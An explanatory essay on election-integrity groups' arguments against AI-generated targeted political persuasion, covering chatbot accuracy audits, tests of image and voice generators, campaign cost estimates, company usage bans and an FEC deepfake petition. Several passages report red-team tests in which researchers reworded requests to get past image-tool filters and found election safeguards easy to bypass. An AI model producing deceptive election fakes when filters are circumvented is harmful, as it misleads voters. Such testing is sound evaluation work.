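# Election-integrity advocates' case against AI-generated targeted political persuasion

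## The groups and their tests of AI tools

Since 2023, civil-society organizations in the United States and Europe have argued that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) endangers elections, and that lawmakers or the AI companies should restrict its political use. Five groups did much of the early work. They use "election integrity" to mean protecting voters from deception and exclusion. Other organizations use the same phrase for campaigns against voter fraud, a different cause with different supporters.

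The Brennan Center for Justice is a nonpartisan institute at New York University's law school that describes itself as part think tank and part advocacy group. Its work includes voting rights and campaign finance. In *AI Insight Forum*, its elections director, Lawrence Norden (2023), told the US Senate that the Center had already worked on AI for more than a year with technical experts and election officials. The Center later published a series of essays that covered political advertising and voter suppression (efforts to stop eligible people from voting, including by deceiving them about how or when to vote). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology policy, tested chatbots on questions about voting and issued recommendations for AI developers in July 2024. Public Citizen, a Washington consumer-advocacy organization,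 petitioned the Federal Election Commission in 2023 to apply existing law to faked recordings of candidates.

The other two work largely or partly in Europe. AlgorithmWatch, a human-rights organization with offices in Berlin and Zurich, audited chatbots before Swiss and German elections. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a charity in the US and a nonprofit company in the UK, tested image and voice generators. It says it wants platforms that help spread hate and disinformation to face greater economic and reputational consequences. All five groups are advocates, and those that ran tests chose their own questions, which is a reason to check how they arrived at each headline number. This doesn't make their counts wrong, and AlgorithmWatch and CCDH both published their prompts and scoring rules.

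The groups warned mostly about deceptive content. Its best-known form is the deepfake, a realistic AI-made recording or image of something that did not happen. Just before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged people to save their vote for the general election. The Brennan Center called this the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter American voters in *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024).

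Targeted political persuasion is a message written for a particular person or group to change how they vote or what they think. Campaigns have long used personal data to send different political messages to small groups or individuals, a practice called microtargeting, and generative AI makes it cheap to write a separate message for each. For example, a campaign might ask a language model for a letter about hospital funding, addressed to nurses over fifty in one county. If every claim in the letter is true and the candidate's name is at the bottom, it deceives nobody. A ban on deepfakes wouldn't cover this letter, even if something is wrong with it, and testing whether a tool will fake a photograph doesn't show whether it would write one like it.

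The line between the two is a little blurred. David Rand of Cornell University, who worked on two studies of persuasion by chatbots, said in remarks quoted in InsideHook's *What Effect Can AI Chatbots Have on Voters?* that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." The letter to the nurses might leave out the candidate's vote to close a hospital. But candidates left out awkward facts long before they had such software, and whether an omission misleads is more a matter of judgment than whether a recording is fabricated. The distinction is also separate from targeting, since a fake photograph posted for everyone to see is deceptive but not targeted.

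### Bing Chat and the German and Swiss elections

AlgorithmWatch's first test fits neither category well, because it measured unintended mistakes. *Generative AI and elections* (2023), a joint study with AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, tested Microsoft's Bing Chat (since renamed Copilot), which combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with a search engine. The researchers asked the chatbot about the Swiss federal election of October 22, 2023 and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse two weeks earlier. Political scientists and local journalists helped them choose questions that voters would plausibly type about how to vote, who was running, what the polls showed and where the parties stood.

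Between August 21 and October 2, automated browsers set up to resemble those of local voters put these questions to the chatbot. The team had written 3,515 prompts but ran only 867, because Microsoft's defenses against automated access kept interrupting the work. Those 867 produced 5,759 question-and-answer pairs. Thirteen coders classified 1,374 of the pairs, finding factual errors in 420 and judging 538 evasive and 416 accurate. The "evasive" label covered refusals and changes of subject, but also answers that merely carried a disclaimer.

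The two organizations gave different figures for the share of errors. Their report and AI Forensics' project summary, *Prompting Elections*, put it at one third, while Helming's press release, *Microsoft's Bing Chat*, put it at "nearly 30%." Neither the report nor the press release explains the difference, but both figures fit the same count of 420 out of 1,374, or 30.6 percent. The report rounds this up to a third, and the press release rounds it down slightly too far. One passage in the report may have added to the confusion by mistakenly giving 30 percent for errors and 31 percent for accurate answers, the reverse of the report's own chart.

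The chatbot got some basic facts wrong, including election dates. In Hesse it frequently named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate, more than a year after he had retired from politics. It reported that a Bavarian party had lost support over a scandal that had helped it in the polls. When asked about controversies, it sometimes invented them, including a story that a Swiss member of parliament had taken money from a lobbying group financed by drug companies. It also attributed wrong information to reliable sources. It cited the Swiss public broadcaster SRF in 39 percent of the incorrect answers, although SRF's own reporting was correct. Errors appeared in 37 percent of answers in German and 20 percent of those in English.

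The study's most convincing evidence comes from asking the same German question about the Hesse candidates thirteen times. About one answer in five was correct, and accuracy did not improve as the election approached, even though the right information was online throughout. After the researchers sent examples to Microsoft, the company announced corrections. A small retest found better answers about polls and the Bavarian scandal, but also further invented controversies about Swiss candidates.

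Later tests with more data found similar problems. In August 2024 AlgorithmWatch repeatedly put 512 prompts about three more German state elections to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Marsh (2024), in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, reported on 107,021 answers and found some improvement, but not enough to make the chatbots a suitable source of political information. Google objected that it could not reproduce the results in its consumer app, because AlgorithmWatch had queried the model through the developer interface. The same difficulty arose again in 2026. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) tested questions that American voters, with and without disabilities, might ask chatbots about the time, place and manner of voting (*CDT Research Shows AI Chatbots Serve Up Election Misinformation*, 2024). It found problems with the responses to more than 60 percent of 77 prompts, according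 to Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?*

### Fake pictures and cloned voices

In early 2024, CCDH tested whether image generators could be used for deliberate deception. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts about the coming US presidential election and tried each on four generators, for a total of 160 runs. Half of the prompts asked for compromising pictures of Biden or Donald Trump, and half for apparent evidence of voter intimidation or fraud, such as ballots in a dumpster. A run counted as a failure if at least two of three assessors agreed that the tool had produced an image that looked real and could mislead. The image could come from a plain request or from a second attempt designed to get past the tool's filters.

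By that standard, the tools failed in 41 percent of all runs and in 59 percent of runs about voting. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published the figures in the first two columns below for each tool. The third column is derived from those figures and from what the center reported about candidates.

| Image tool | All prompts | Voting prompts | Candidate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
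| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 38% | 75% | 0% |
| DreamStudio | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 28% | 55% | 0% |

The zeros indicate that Microsoft and OpenAI had built filters to protect the two candidates, but both companies' products still produced fake evidence of fraud more than half the time. Both companies' usage policies, which set rules for customers, also prohibited deceptive election content. DreamStudio deserves less credit for its fairly low score, since it rarely refused a request and did well mainly because its pictures contained visible mistakes.

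Voice-cloning tools performed worse. In May 2024, CCDH tested six of them, asking each to produce five false statements in the voices of eight American, British and EU politicians. Of 240 runs, 193 produced a convincing clip. Only 25 were blocked, all by ElevenLabs, which protected the American and British politicians but not the EU ones. The other 22 runs produced clips that were too poor to be convincing, a protection that would disappear with a better model. One tool, Invideo AI, turned a single false sentence about bomb threats into a minute-long speech in Biden's voice urging people to stay away from the polls.

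Midjourney had pledged to block images of Biden and Trump before the election. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate retested Midjourney in June 2024, the tool still produced misleading images of the two men in 50 percent of tests, according to the group's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024).

CCDH's tests thoroughly established whether each tool would produce false content for somebody who wanted it, and the differences between tools support its claim that companies could do better if they tried. The percentages don't measure how often ordinary users get such images, because CCDH picked requests that a bad actor might make and kept trying when the first one failed. No voters saw the results, so the tests contain no evidence about persuasion. As some evidence of circulation, CCDH reported that the number of user-written fact-checks on X that mentioned AI grew by an average of 130 percent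 a month between January 2023 and January 2024. This shows that people wrote about AI fakes more often, but not how many voters believed one. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) concluded that generative AI had not caused the widespread catastrophe that some had feared in 2024, but warned against taking this for stability.

Neither set of tests applies to the letter to the nurses, because the researchers never asked a tool to write an honest argument aimed at a particular kind of voter. The results therefore don't show whether a tool would write one, or how good the argument would be.

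### What the 2026 tests found

The 2023 and 2024 scores are out of date because the companies have since replaced or revised the products tested. Newer tests show that chatbots have become fairly good at rejecting election falsehoods, but image tools still illustrate them.

The Brennan Center ran its own study between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, such as those about rigged voting machines and mass fraud, and pressed six chatbots to agree, but none did. Norden told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that this surprised him because chatbots tend to flatter their users and he had expected them to agree. However, half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error.

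That last figure resembles the Bing Chat result from three years earlier, but the errors were different. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. This error is less serious than a wrong election date because the rest of the rebuttal was sound. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, similarly found that chatbots mostly pushed back against falsehoods spread by foreign states, though AI summaries in search results did so less reliably.

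The best recent evidence on practical questions about voting comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), ISD put 2,400 prompts to six models in June 2026, in English and Spanish, covering ten states. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 29 percent were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. More than half of those were correct but left out something a voter would need. About 12 percent of all the answers were outdated or wrong. That is probably the figure to compare with Bing Chat's 31 percent, though the elections and questions differ too much for the comparison to be precise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89 percent of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61 percent. The overall rate of complete and accurate answers was 71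 percent in English and 55 percent in Spanish. When the researchers fed the models false claims in English, no model affirmed them more than 4 percent of the time.

ISD chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, where errors are more likely, so its results may overstate the models' error rate for the country as a whole. It ran each prompt only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, a practice Google complained about in 2024.

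The results for fabricated media are worse. Every tool that the Brennan Center tested produced convincing false material, including a fake federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. In September, Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, also found that the election safeguards on six popular models were easy to bypass. Norden co-wrote the August study with six others, so this is not really independent confirmation. When the Center repeated its image tests on six generators in October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered requests for images of election fraud with cartoons. Google's Gemini had dropped the visible watermark it used in the spring, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

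Most chatbots also failed to recognize AI-made images, sometimes including their own. A California law in force since August 2026 requires companies to embed digital labels in the images their tools generate, but Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots did not check for them. Norden said Gemini was the only exception he had seen.

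In their studies, neither the Brennan Center nor ISD asked a model to write honest, tailored political arguments. The closest the Brennan Center has come is *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026), a piece by an outside contributor that it published two days after the midterms. Bayar turns from deepfakes to chatbots that campaigns themselves deploy, but the risk he puts first is still that voters will receive false information, or promises the campaign may not endorse. A campaign could fully address this objection to inaccuracy and still send a different argument to every voter.

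## The arguments from scale, manipulation and unequal targeting

Most of the case against honest but tailored AI messages comes from CDT and the Brennan Center. *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024) sets out CDT's institutional position. The Brennan Center's own position is mainly on voter suppression. Outside contributors wrote the articles on its website about ordinary political advertising and campaign chatbots, and their views aren't necessarily the Center's.

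### A different message for every voter

George W. Bush's campaign sorted voters into segments as small as several thousand people, and Barack Obama's 2008 campaign sent messages to groups of a few hundred, according to Tech Policy Press' *What You Need to Know About Generative AI's Emerging Role*. The labor of writing each version limited this targeting. In *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, an essay for the Brennan Center, outside contributors LaChapelle and Tucker (2023) observed that free chatbots could adjust a message for different groups hundreds or thousands of times a day. Harper, writing for CDT, made a similar point about analyzing voter data and writing messages.

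The argument from scale has three premises: labor used to limit how many versions of a message a campaign could write, AI removes that limit, and tailored messages persuade people better than general ones. If all three are true, campaigns can now influence more voters than before. The third premise is the least certain. Harper cited several studies in which automated microtargeting made messages more persuasive, while the Brennan Center cited one that cast doubt on GPT-4's ability to achieve this. The Center's version of the argument assumes less about tailoring, since "even a small effect multiplied by the millions could become meaningful." But rival campaigns can multiply their messages too, and some of the effects will cancel out.

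Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that anything bad will happen. LaChapelle and Tucker listed scale among the benefits of AI for campaigns, whereas the Brennan Center was writing about lies meant to keep people from voting. Cheap text makes it easier both to campaign and to spread such lies. The Biden robocall in New Hampshire reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to create.

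Scale creates a problem even for honest campaigns because nobody can read everything they send. A staff of five can check twenty versions of a letter but not twenty thousand. Journalists and opponents can't check that many either, and they may never see most of the versions.

### What a million dollars would buy

In an article for MIT Technology Review, Tal Feldman of Yale Law School and Aneesh Pappu of Stanford estimated that anyone could generate personalized conversational messages for every registered voter in America for less than a million dollars, and for the 80,000 swing voters who decided the 2016 election for less than $3,000. Pappu repeated both figures in *How AI threatens the communities that sustain democracy* and wrote that the economics "are what should truly alarm us."

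AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that may be a word or part of one. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Feldman and Pappu assumed about 2,700 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words, for each of 174 million voters. That is about 470 billion tokens, so a total cost under $1 million implies a price under $2.13 per million tokens.

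Their other figure, $3,000 for 80,000 voters, is harder to reconcile with that price. Messages of the same length for that many voters would take 216 million tokens and cost about $460. Either $3,000 was a very loose upper limit or they had a more expensive model in mind, in which case messages for the whole country could cost as much as $6.5 million.

Prices in late 2026 vary greatly between models. The table applies Feldman and Pappu's token counts to three OpenAI models. The price of GPT-6 Luna comes from Franzen (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, and the November prices of the other two come from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The table uses the output rate for every token, which is the rate for text the model writes and is higher than the rate for text it reads.

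| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 174 million voters | 80,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $235,000 | $108 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4.7 million | $2,160 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $18.8 million | $8,640 |

So the million-dollar claim easily holds for a cheap model but not for the better ones, though a presidential campaign could afford any of them. The actual cost could be lower, because the voter would write some of the 2,700 tokens. It could also be higher, because the model has to process the conversation and the campaign's instructions again before each reply, and OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning as output. If hidden reasoning tripled the output, Luna would still cost about $700,000.

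The estimate also leaves out expenses that have little to do with AI, such as voter data and message delivery. A campaign also needs voters to respond. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned political action committee hired the company Convos to text more than a million voters. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, this produced just over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about one for every hundred people contacted.

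At that rate, texting all 174 million registered voters would start about 1.7 million conversations, which GPT-6.2 Sol could write for around $47,000. If each outgoing text cost even one cent, the opening messages would cost $1.74 million. Feldman and Pappu were right that the writing is now almost free, but a campaign can't buy 174 million conversations at any of the prices in the table, because most people won't reply. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that experiments and real campaigns generally differ in this way.

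### Where tailoring becomes manipulation

Advocates who object to an accurate message as manipulative need to show that tailoring can bypass a voter's judgment, and that AI makes this easier or more common. If both are true, a campaign can wrong voters without telling them anything false.

Harper warned that misuse of microtargeting could threaten people's privacy, spread misinformation, polarize or radicalize voters, and endanger vulnerable groups. The privacy complaint is about how a campaign gets and uses personal data, so it would apply even if the resulting letter were unpersuasive. The misinformation complaint is about false content. Of these concerns, polarization most clearly applies to accurate messages, and Harper's explanation of how it might happen is mainly about chatbots that remember their users.

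In his example, someone asks a chatbot how climate change works. The chatbot infers that the user leans left and later gives left-leaning answers about immigration or health care. A user who has expressed support for Trump might get more criticism of Trump's rivals, or biased answers about their voting records. Harper added that outside researchers would struggle to detect the pattern, because each user would see different answers and testing would require elaborate fake personas.

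This is a reasonable worry about chatbots, but not really about campaigns, because nobody in the example is trying to win the user's vote. People would probably become more attached to views they already hold. The chatbots refused to endorse conspiracy theories in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, which is mildly reassuring, but slanted answers about health care would be subtler and harder to catch.

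LaChapelle and Tucker, writing from the campaign's point of view, worried about losing control of the message. They asked ChatGPT for a social media ad for a fictional candidate. It produced slogans such as "a brighter future" and committed the candidate to creating local jobs and lowering prescription drug costs, neither of which was in the prompt. The prompt was politically neutral, but the ad called for a "Vote for Progress" and supported a pathway to citizenship for immigrants. In response to other prompts, ChatGPT made up website addresses and social media handles. Other AI tools produced similar ads.

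This was an illustration with 2023 software rather than a systematic test, and a model given almost no information about a candidate has to fill the ad with other material. The ad's blandness also counts against the argument from scale, as LaChapelle and Tucker recognized when they wrote that personalization might be less powerful than it seems. They expected the market to help because advertising platforms reward ads that people engage with. That should discourage dull ads, but there is no obvious reason it would discourage false promises, which can be very engaging.

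More importantly, they argue that AI may present different positions to different groups. A model that writes for each group separately won't necessarily keep the candidate's positions consistent, and the campaign may not notice. LaChapelle and Tucker feared that unfulfilled promises would disillusion voters, and that campaigns could face fraud claims if they raised money on invented promises.

Targeting can harm voters even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose the candidate who wrote to the nurses about hospital funding also writes to retired homeowners about cutting taxes. Each letter may be accurate, and the two policies may even be compatible, but neither group can ask how the policies fit together unless it sees both letters. Human campaigns have always done some of this, but thousands of versions make it much harder for anyone to put the candidate's whole message together. This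 is probably the best objection to honest targeting in this material.

#### The texting bots of 2026

In January 2026, Harper said that campaigns had used AI for speed rather than to persuade voters, according to Marketplace's *How U.S. political campaigns have used generative AI* (2026). By July, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), companies were training bots to sound like candidates in text messages and to converse with thousands of voters at once. Aaron Sheeks, who runs one of these companies, Akillion, called his product "a trained AI employee" that can discuss police reform, education or taxes. The bots also record what each voter wants from a representative, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. Others in the political texting business told NPR that texts are a limited and annoying tool and that AI won't improve them. In late October,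 CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that campaigns were still experimenting with the bots to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

Convos trained its Wisconsin bot on the voting history and policy positions of Chris Taylor, the candidate it was supporting, according to Deseret News (2026). That training probably makes invented promises less likely than in LaChapelle and Tucker's experiment, but it can't rule them out, because voters can ask about subjects on which the candidate has never taken a position. Bayar's warning in November extended LaChapelle and Tucker's objection from ads to conversations, but the Brennan Center itself has said little about campaign bots that stay accurate.

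#### A test for manipulation

A volunteer who knocks on doors also learns what worries people and adjusts what she says next. Most people would call that listening, so it is fair to ask what would make it manipulation when a bot does it.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguished persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. By this standard, the letter to the nurses is persuasion, since they can look up the hospital's budget and disagree. A bot that convinces voters they are texting with the candidate would be manipulating them, even if everything it told them about policy were true.

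Neither CDT nor the Brennan Center has proposed a comparable test for tailored messages. Harper's closest recommendation is a rule against misleading people into voting differently than they would with accurate information. A broad reading of that rule could cover a letter that left out the candidate's vote to close a hospital, if the nurses would have voted differently had they known. But it would also cover much traditional campaigning, and Harper's own examples were forged endorsements and claims that elections are rigged.

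Simon's definition also has a gap, because a campaign might exploit people without deceiving them. The Brennan Center imagined systems that judge a voter's emotional state from tone of voice, exploit racial or religious identity, or build a long relationship with the voter, as the companion chatbot Replika does. It was describing ways to discourage voting, and it acknowledged that the AI of 2024 could detect emotions only crudely. But a campaign could use the same methods to win votes, even with true statements. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy listed emotional manipulation among possible objections to campaign chatbots, though it said they might also leave voters better informed.

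One possible test for distinguishing manipulation from ordinary tailoring is whether a technique would still work if the voter knew about it. Nurses who learned that a letter had gone only to nurses would probably not mind. But a voter who learned that a friendly bot had waited to bring up crime until she sounded anxious might well stop listening. The advocates have not adopted this standard or any other, so a company that wanted to ban manipulation and permit ordinary tailoring would have to define the difference itself.

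### Unequal targeting

The third argument is that AI-generated persuasion will harm some communities more than others, even if it barely affects the average voter. Its premises are that some communities already receive more deceptive messages or weaker protection than others, and that AI makes such messages cheaper without closing the gap in protection. The argument covers three different problems, only one of which involves deliberate targeting.

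The Brennan Center has documented deception aimed at particular communities in the most detail. It traced at least 25 years of deceptions meant to keep minority citizens from voting, from flyers to robocalls to social media. In 2018 and 2020, operatives spread false claims among Latino communities online that immigration officers were patrolling polling places. A fake Hillary Clinton ad showed a Black woman with an "African Americans for Hillary" sign and told people to vote from home, which they couldn't do. In 2023, a jury convicted Douglass Mackey, who had shared the ad, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 for lack of evidence that he had joined a conspiracy.

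The history shows convincingly that people who want to suppress votes choose their targets by race and origin. It doesn't show that AI has increased the practice, and the Center said in 2024 that AI's effect on that year's election was still unclear. The Center forecast that AI would remove clues that used to expose foreign operations, such as bad translations and thousands of identical posts.

Some voter suppression involves no persuasion. A program called EagleAI compares voter rolls with public records of uneven quality, including online obituaries, and helps activists prepare challenges to people's registrations in a few clicks. Even before such tools were common, a handful of activists in Georgia had challenged close to 100,000 registrations, causing trouble especially for homeless voters and people with health conditions. Such challenges may be a more serious threat than any tailored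 message, but rules about AI-written persuasion would not stop them.

Other cases come closer to ordinary politics. During the 2016 campaign, Russian operatives urged Black Americans to boycott the election, often while posing as Black Americans. The false identities made these appeals deceptive. An activist who openly argues that neither party deserves Black voters' support is acting legitimately, even if the effect on turnout is the same.

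Safeguards are also weaker in languages other than English, which is a separate problem because nobody has to intend it. Harper wrote that automated systems are worse at detecting harmful content in translation because they have less high-quality training data and there are fewer tests of their performance. He feared that someone could swing a close state by cloning the voice of a figure whom a language minority trusts. The ISD and AlgorithmWatch tests, which found weaker answers in Spanish and German, support this argument only indirectly, because they measured the quality of information rather than whether a filter would block a fake.

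AI models may also misrepresent the people a campaign is trying to reach. LaChapelle and Tucker cited a study in which nine widely used AI tools could not accurately reflect the political opinions of different US demographic groups, even with extra prompting. A campaign that relied on such a tool might write to a stereotype and never learn what those voters care about. This would disadvantage the voters, but it is hard to reconcile with the fear of manipulation, because a model that misrepresents a group is less likely to identify exactly what will persuade it. Newer models may be more accurate, which would reduce the concern about misrepresentation but increase the concern about manipulation.

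### Cheap tools and poorer campaigns

The main counterargument, which the critics themselves accept, is that AI helps candidates who can't afford a large staff. Harper wrote for CDT that responsible use could let challengers reach constituents more affordably and compete with a well-funded incumbent, "giving voters better information about their choices." LaChapelle and Tucker thought small campaigns could now produce targeted ads as sophisticated as those of wealthy ones.

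This is a good answer to part of the argument from scale. If the worry is that rich campaigns can tailor their messages and poor ones can't, making the writing almost free narrows the gap. It doesn't close the gap, because voter data and delivery still cost money and the incumbent can use the same software. The best-documented early user, the committee that hired Convos, was also hardly an underdog. It could afford to text a million people, and its candidate won by a large margin.

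The counterargument is much weaker against the argument from manipulation. A poorly funded candidate can mislead voters as easily as a rich one, and LaChapelle and Tucker pointed out that campaigns with few staff are the least able to check what AI writes for them. The campaigns that gain most from the software are therefore also the most likely to send voters promises that their candidates never made.

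On unequal targeting, lower costs help anyone who wants to deceive a particular community, but they can also help candidates reach voters in more languages. A city council candidate who could never have paid for translators can now write to voters in Spanish or Vietnamese, many of whom may never have heard from a local candidate in their own language. The candidate would still need someone who speaks the language to check the letter, and someone who knows the community well enough to notice when the model misrepresents people's concerns.

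## The proposed bans and disclosure rules, and what became of them

A candidate for Congress could have a language model write a truthful message about health costs and send it only to women under 40. Most of the remedies advocates proposed would not apply to this message. The table compares those remedies with the rules now in force.

| Remedy | Who must comply | What it restricts | Effect on the message |
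|---|---|---|---|
| CDT's proposed company rules | Users of AI tools | All campaign use and demographic targeting | Forbidden |
| OpenAI's rules, late 2026 | OpenAI's users | Campaign messages at scale or for particular groups | Forbidden |
| Public Citizen's proposed federal rule | Federal candidates and their agents | Unlabeled deepfakes of opponents | None |
| Brennan Center's proposed bot labels | Campaigns, parties and political committees | Unlabeled bots | A label, if a bot sends it and can reply |
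| State deepfake laws | Varies | Deceptive images, audio and video | Generally none |
| EU political advertising regulation | Advertisers and platforms | Use of personal data to target online ads | Needs each recipient's consent |

### Company bans

In CDT's July 2024 brief, Harper asked AI developers to prohibit political campaigning and demographic targeting, "at least in the short term." The ban would apply to everyone, not just campaigns. It would cover writing text for campaign messages, fundraising and advertisements, as well as analyzing data about voters. For example, a model could not write a message on health costs or pick out which women should get it.

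Harper's reasons included the fears about targeting and the lack of evidence. Research on how campaigns used the technology had barely begun, and he admitted that "we simply don't yet know enough." That is a reasonable argument for a temporary ban, but somebody has to decide when to lift it. Harper asked companies to set transparent goals for political uses in the longer term, but he didn't say what evidence would be enough. He also thought that AI could help poorly funded challengers, and an open-ended ban would deny them that help in one election after another.

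He made two narrower requests. The first was to bar political advertisers from the AI tools in Meta's and Google's advertising services, because a campaign could use them to darken an opponent's skin or change the context of a statement. A platform could switch the tools off for any ad declared political, but it would need automated detection to catch advertisers who lied. The second request was to stop chatbots from using their memory of a user when answering political questions. This would change the answer a woman under 40 gets when she asks a chatbot about health costs, but it wouldn't affect the messages campaigns send her.

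OpenAI had banned much of this before CDT asked. Its 2023 rules prohibited producing campaign materials in high volumes, aiming them at specific demographics and building campaign chatbots, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The same article described a Washington Post investigation that found little sign of enforcement. ChatGPT immediately complied when asked for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump. The Mozilla Foundation later made personalized campaign ads in about five minutes with an ordinary subscription. OpenAI said at the time that it had a ban because it was still studying how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion.

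In January 2024, OpenAI banned Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Representative Dean Phillips for a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited money) supporting his presidential campaign. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* noted that the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, and OpenAI's rules can't prevent that.

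By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* had reduced the ban to a few words about campaigning and lobbying, and the details now appear on a separate help page. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibited "individualized or segmented campaign messages for distribution," even if a human reviewed each one. It also prohibited using the tools to decide which voter should get which message, but it allowed campaigns to use ChatGPT to help draft speeches. A candidate could therefore get help with a speech on health costs for a room full of women under 40, but couldn't have ChatGPT turn it into an email to the same women. The distinction makes some sense if the worry is scale, because a speech takes a person's time to deliver, unlike an email, but it otherwise looks arbitrary.

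OpenAI's reason for the ban has also changed. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI said it would keep the prohibition while the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies develop norms for AI in politics. Experiments that measure how persuasive a model is can't establish when those norms have developed far enough. The ban began as a response to missing evidence, but it could therefore remain in place after researchers have gathered that evidence.

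Anthropic, by contrast, relaxed its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content in a revision that took effect in September 2025. The revision allowed political writing but continued to prohibit deception and voter targeting. Under those terms, Claude could presumably write the argument about health costs, but a campaign couldn't use it to target women under 40.

#### Who was paying for ChatGPT

In September 2026 the Washington Post reported that 39 congressional candidates had disclosed paying for OpenAI subscriptions during the election cycle. About 30 political action committees and parties had also paid the company. The Republican National Committee paid the most, roughly $9,700. These figures come from the excerpt in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026).

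A subscription doesn't breach OpenAI's rules, which let campaigns use ChatGPT for research, planning and internal memos. Only two of the 39 said in their filings that they had used it for advertising. But consultants told the Post that the filings understate the use of such tools, and the Republican strategist Eric Wilson said people mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts.

The Post's own tests are better evidence of weak enforcement. In late July and early August, its reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. When they repeated the request around the start of September, it refused to target a demographic group but offered general fundraising language. ChatGPT also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate and then refused an identical request later the same day. OpenAI's rule would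 clearly forbid the message on health costs, but a campaign might still get it by repeating the request.

### Public Citizen's petition

A company can refuse to write campaign messages for anyone, but the First Amendment leaves the US government much less freedom to restrict political speech. Public Citizen therefore asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, to apply an existing offence, fraudulent misrepresentation, to deepfakes.

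The law bars federal candidates and their agents from posing as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. It also bars anyone from posing as acting for a candidate or party to raise money. Public Citizen argued in its May 2023 *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against ‘Fraudulent Misrepresentation’* that a candidate who fakes a video of an opponent is fraudulently speaking for that opponent.

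The commissioners split 3–3 in June, so the commission took no action (Roll Call, *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads*, 2023). The vote followed party lines, but Gersony (2023), in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*, reported that both a Democrat and a Republican doubted the commission's authority. Public Citizen filed again on July 13, adding an exception for content with a clear and conspicuous notice that AI had generated it and that it did not show real events. This time the commission voted 6–0 to invite public comment (Roll Call, *Effort to regulate ‘deepfake’ political ads moves forward*, 2023), and it received more than 2,000 responses.

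#### The dispute over authority

Sean Cooksey, the commission's Republican chairman, made the legal objection in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition* that the offence is about lying over who is behind a message. He cited a Republican congressional campaign in 2000 that had mailed a letter attacking its Democratic opponent under the letterhead of the county's Democrats. The only sign of the real sender was in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. He thought an ad that fabricates an opponent's words but openly names its sponsor was closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. In its comment *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the Institute for Free Speech, a group that opposes many campaign regulations, also urged the commission to reject the petition as beyond its powers.

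Public Citizen (2023) had already answered the point about sponsors in its comment to the commission. It argued that if Candidate Jones posts a fake video of Candidate Smith saying that the sun revolves around the earth, voters may know that Jones posted it and still believe that Smith said it. Only a notice that the video is fake would correct them. The argument is right about how such a video misleads people, but the statute refers to candidates who misrepresent themselves as acting for someone else, and Cooksey's reading probably fits those words better. The Brennan Center (2023) supported the petition, though it too acknowledged that comprehensive regulation would likely need Congress.

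#### The free-speech objection

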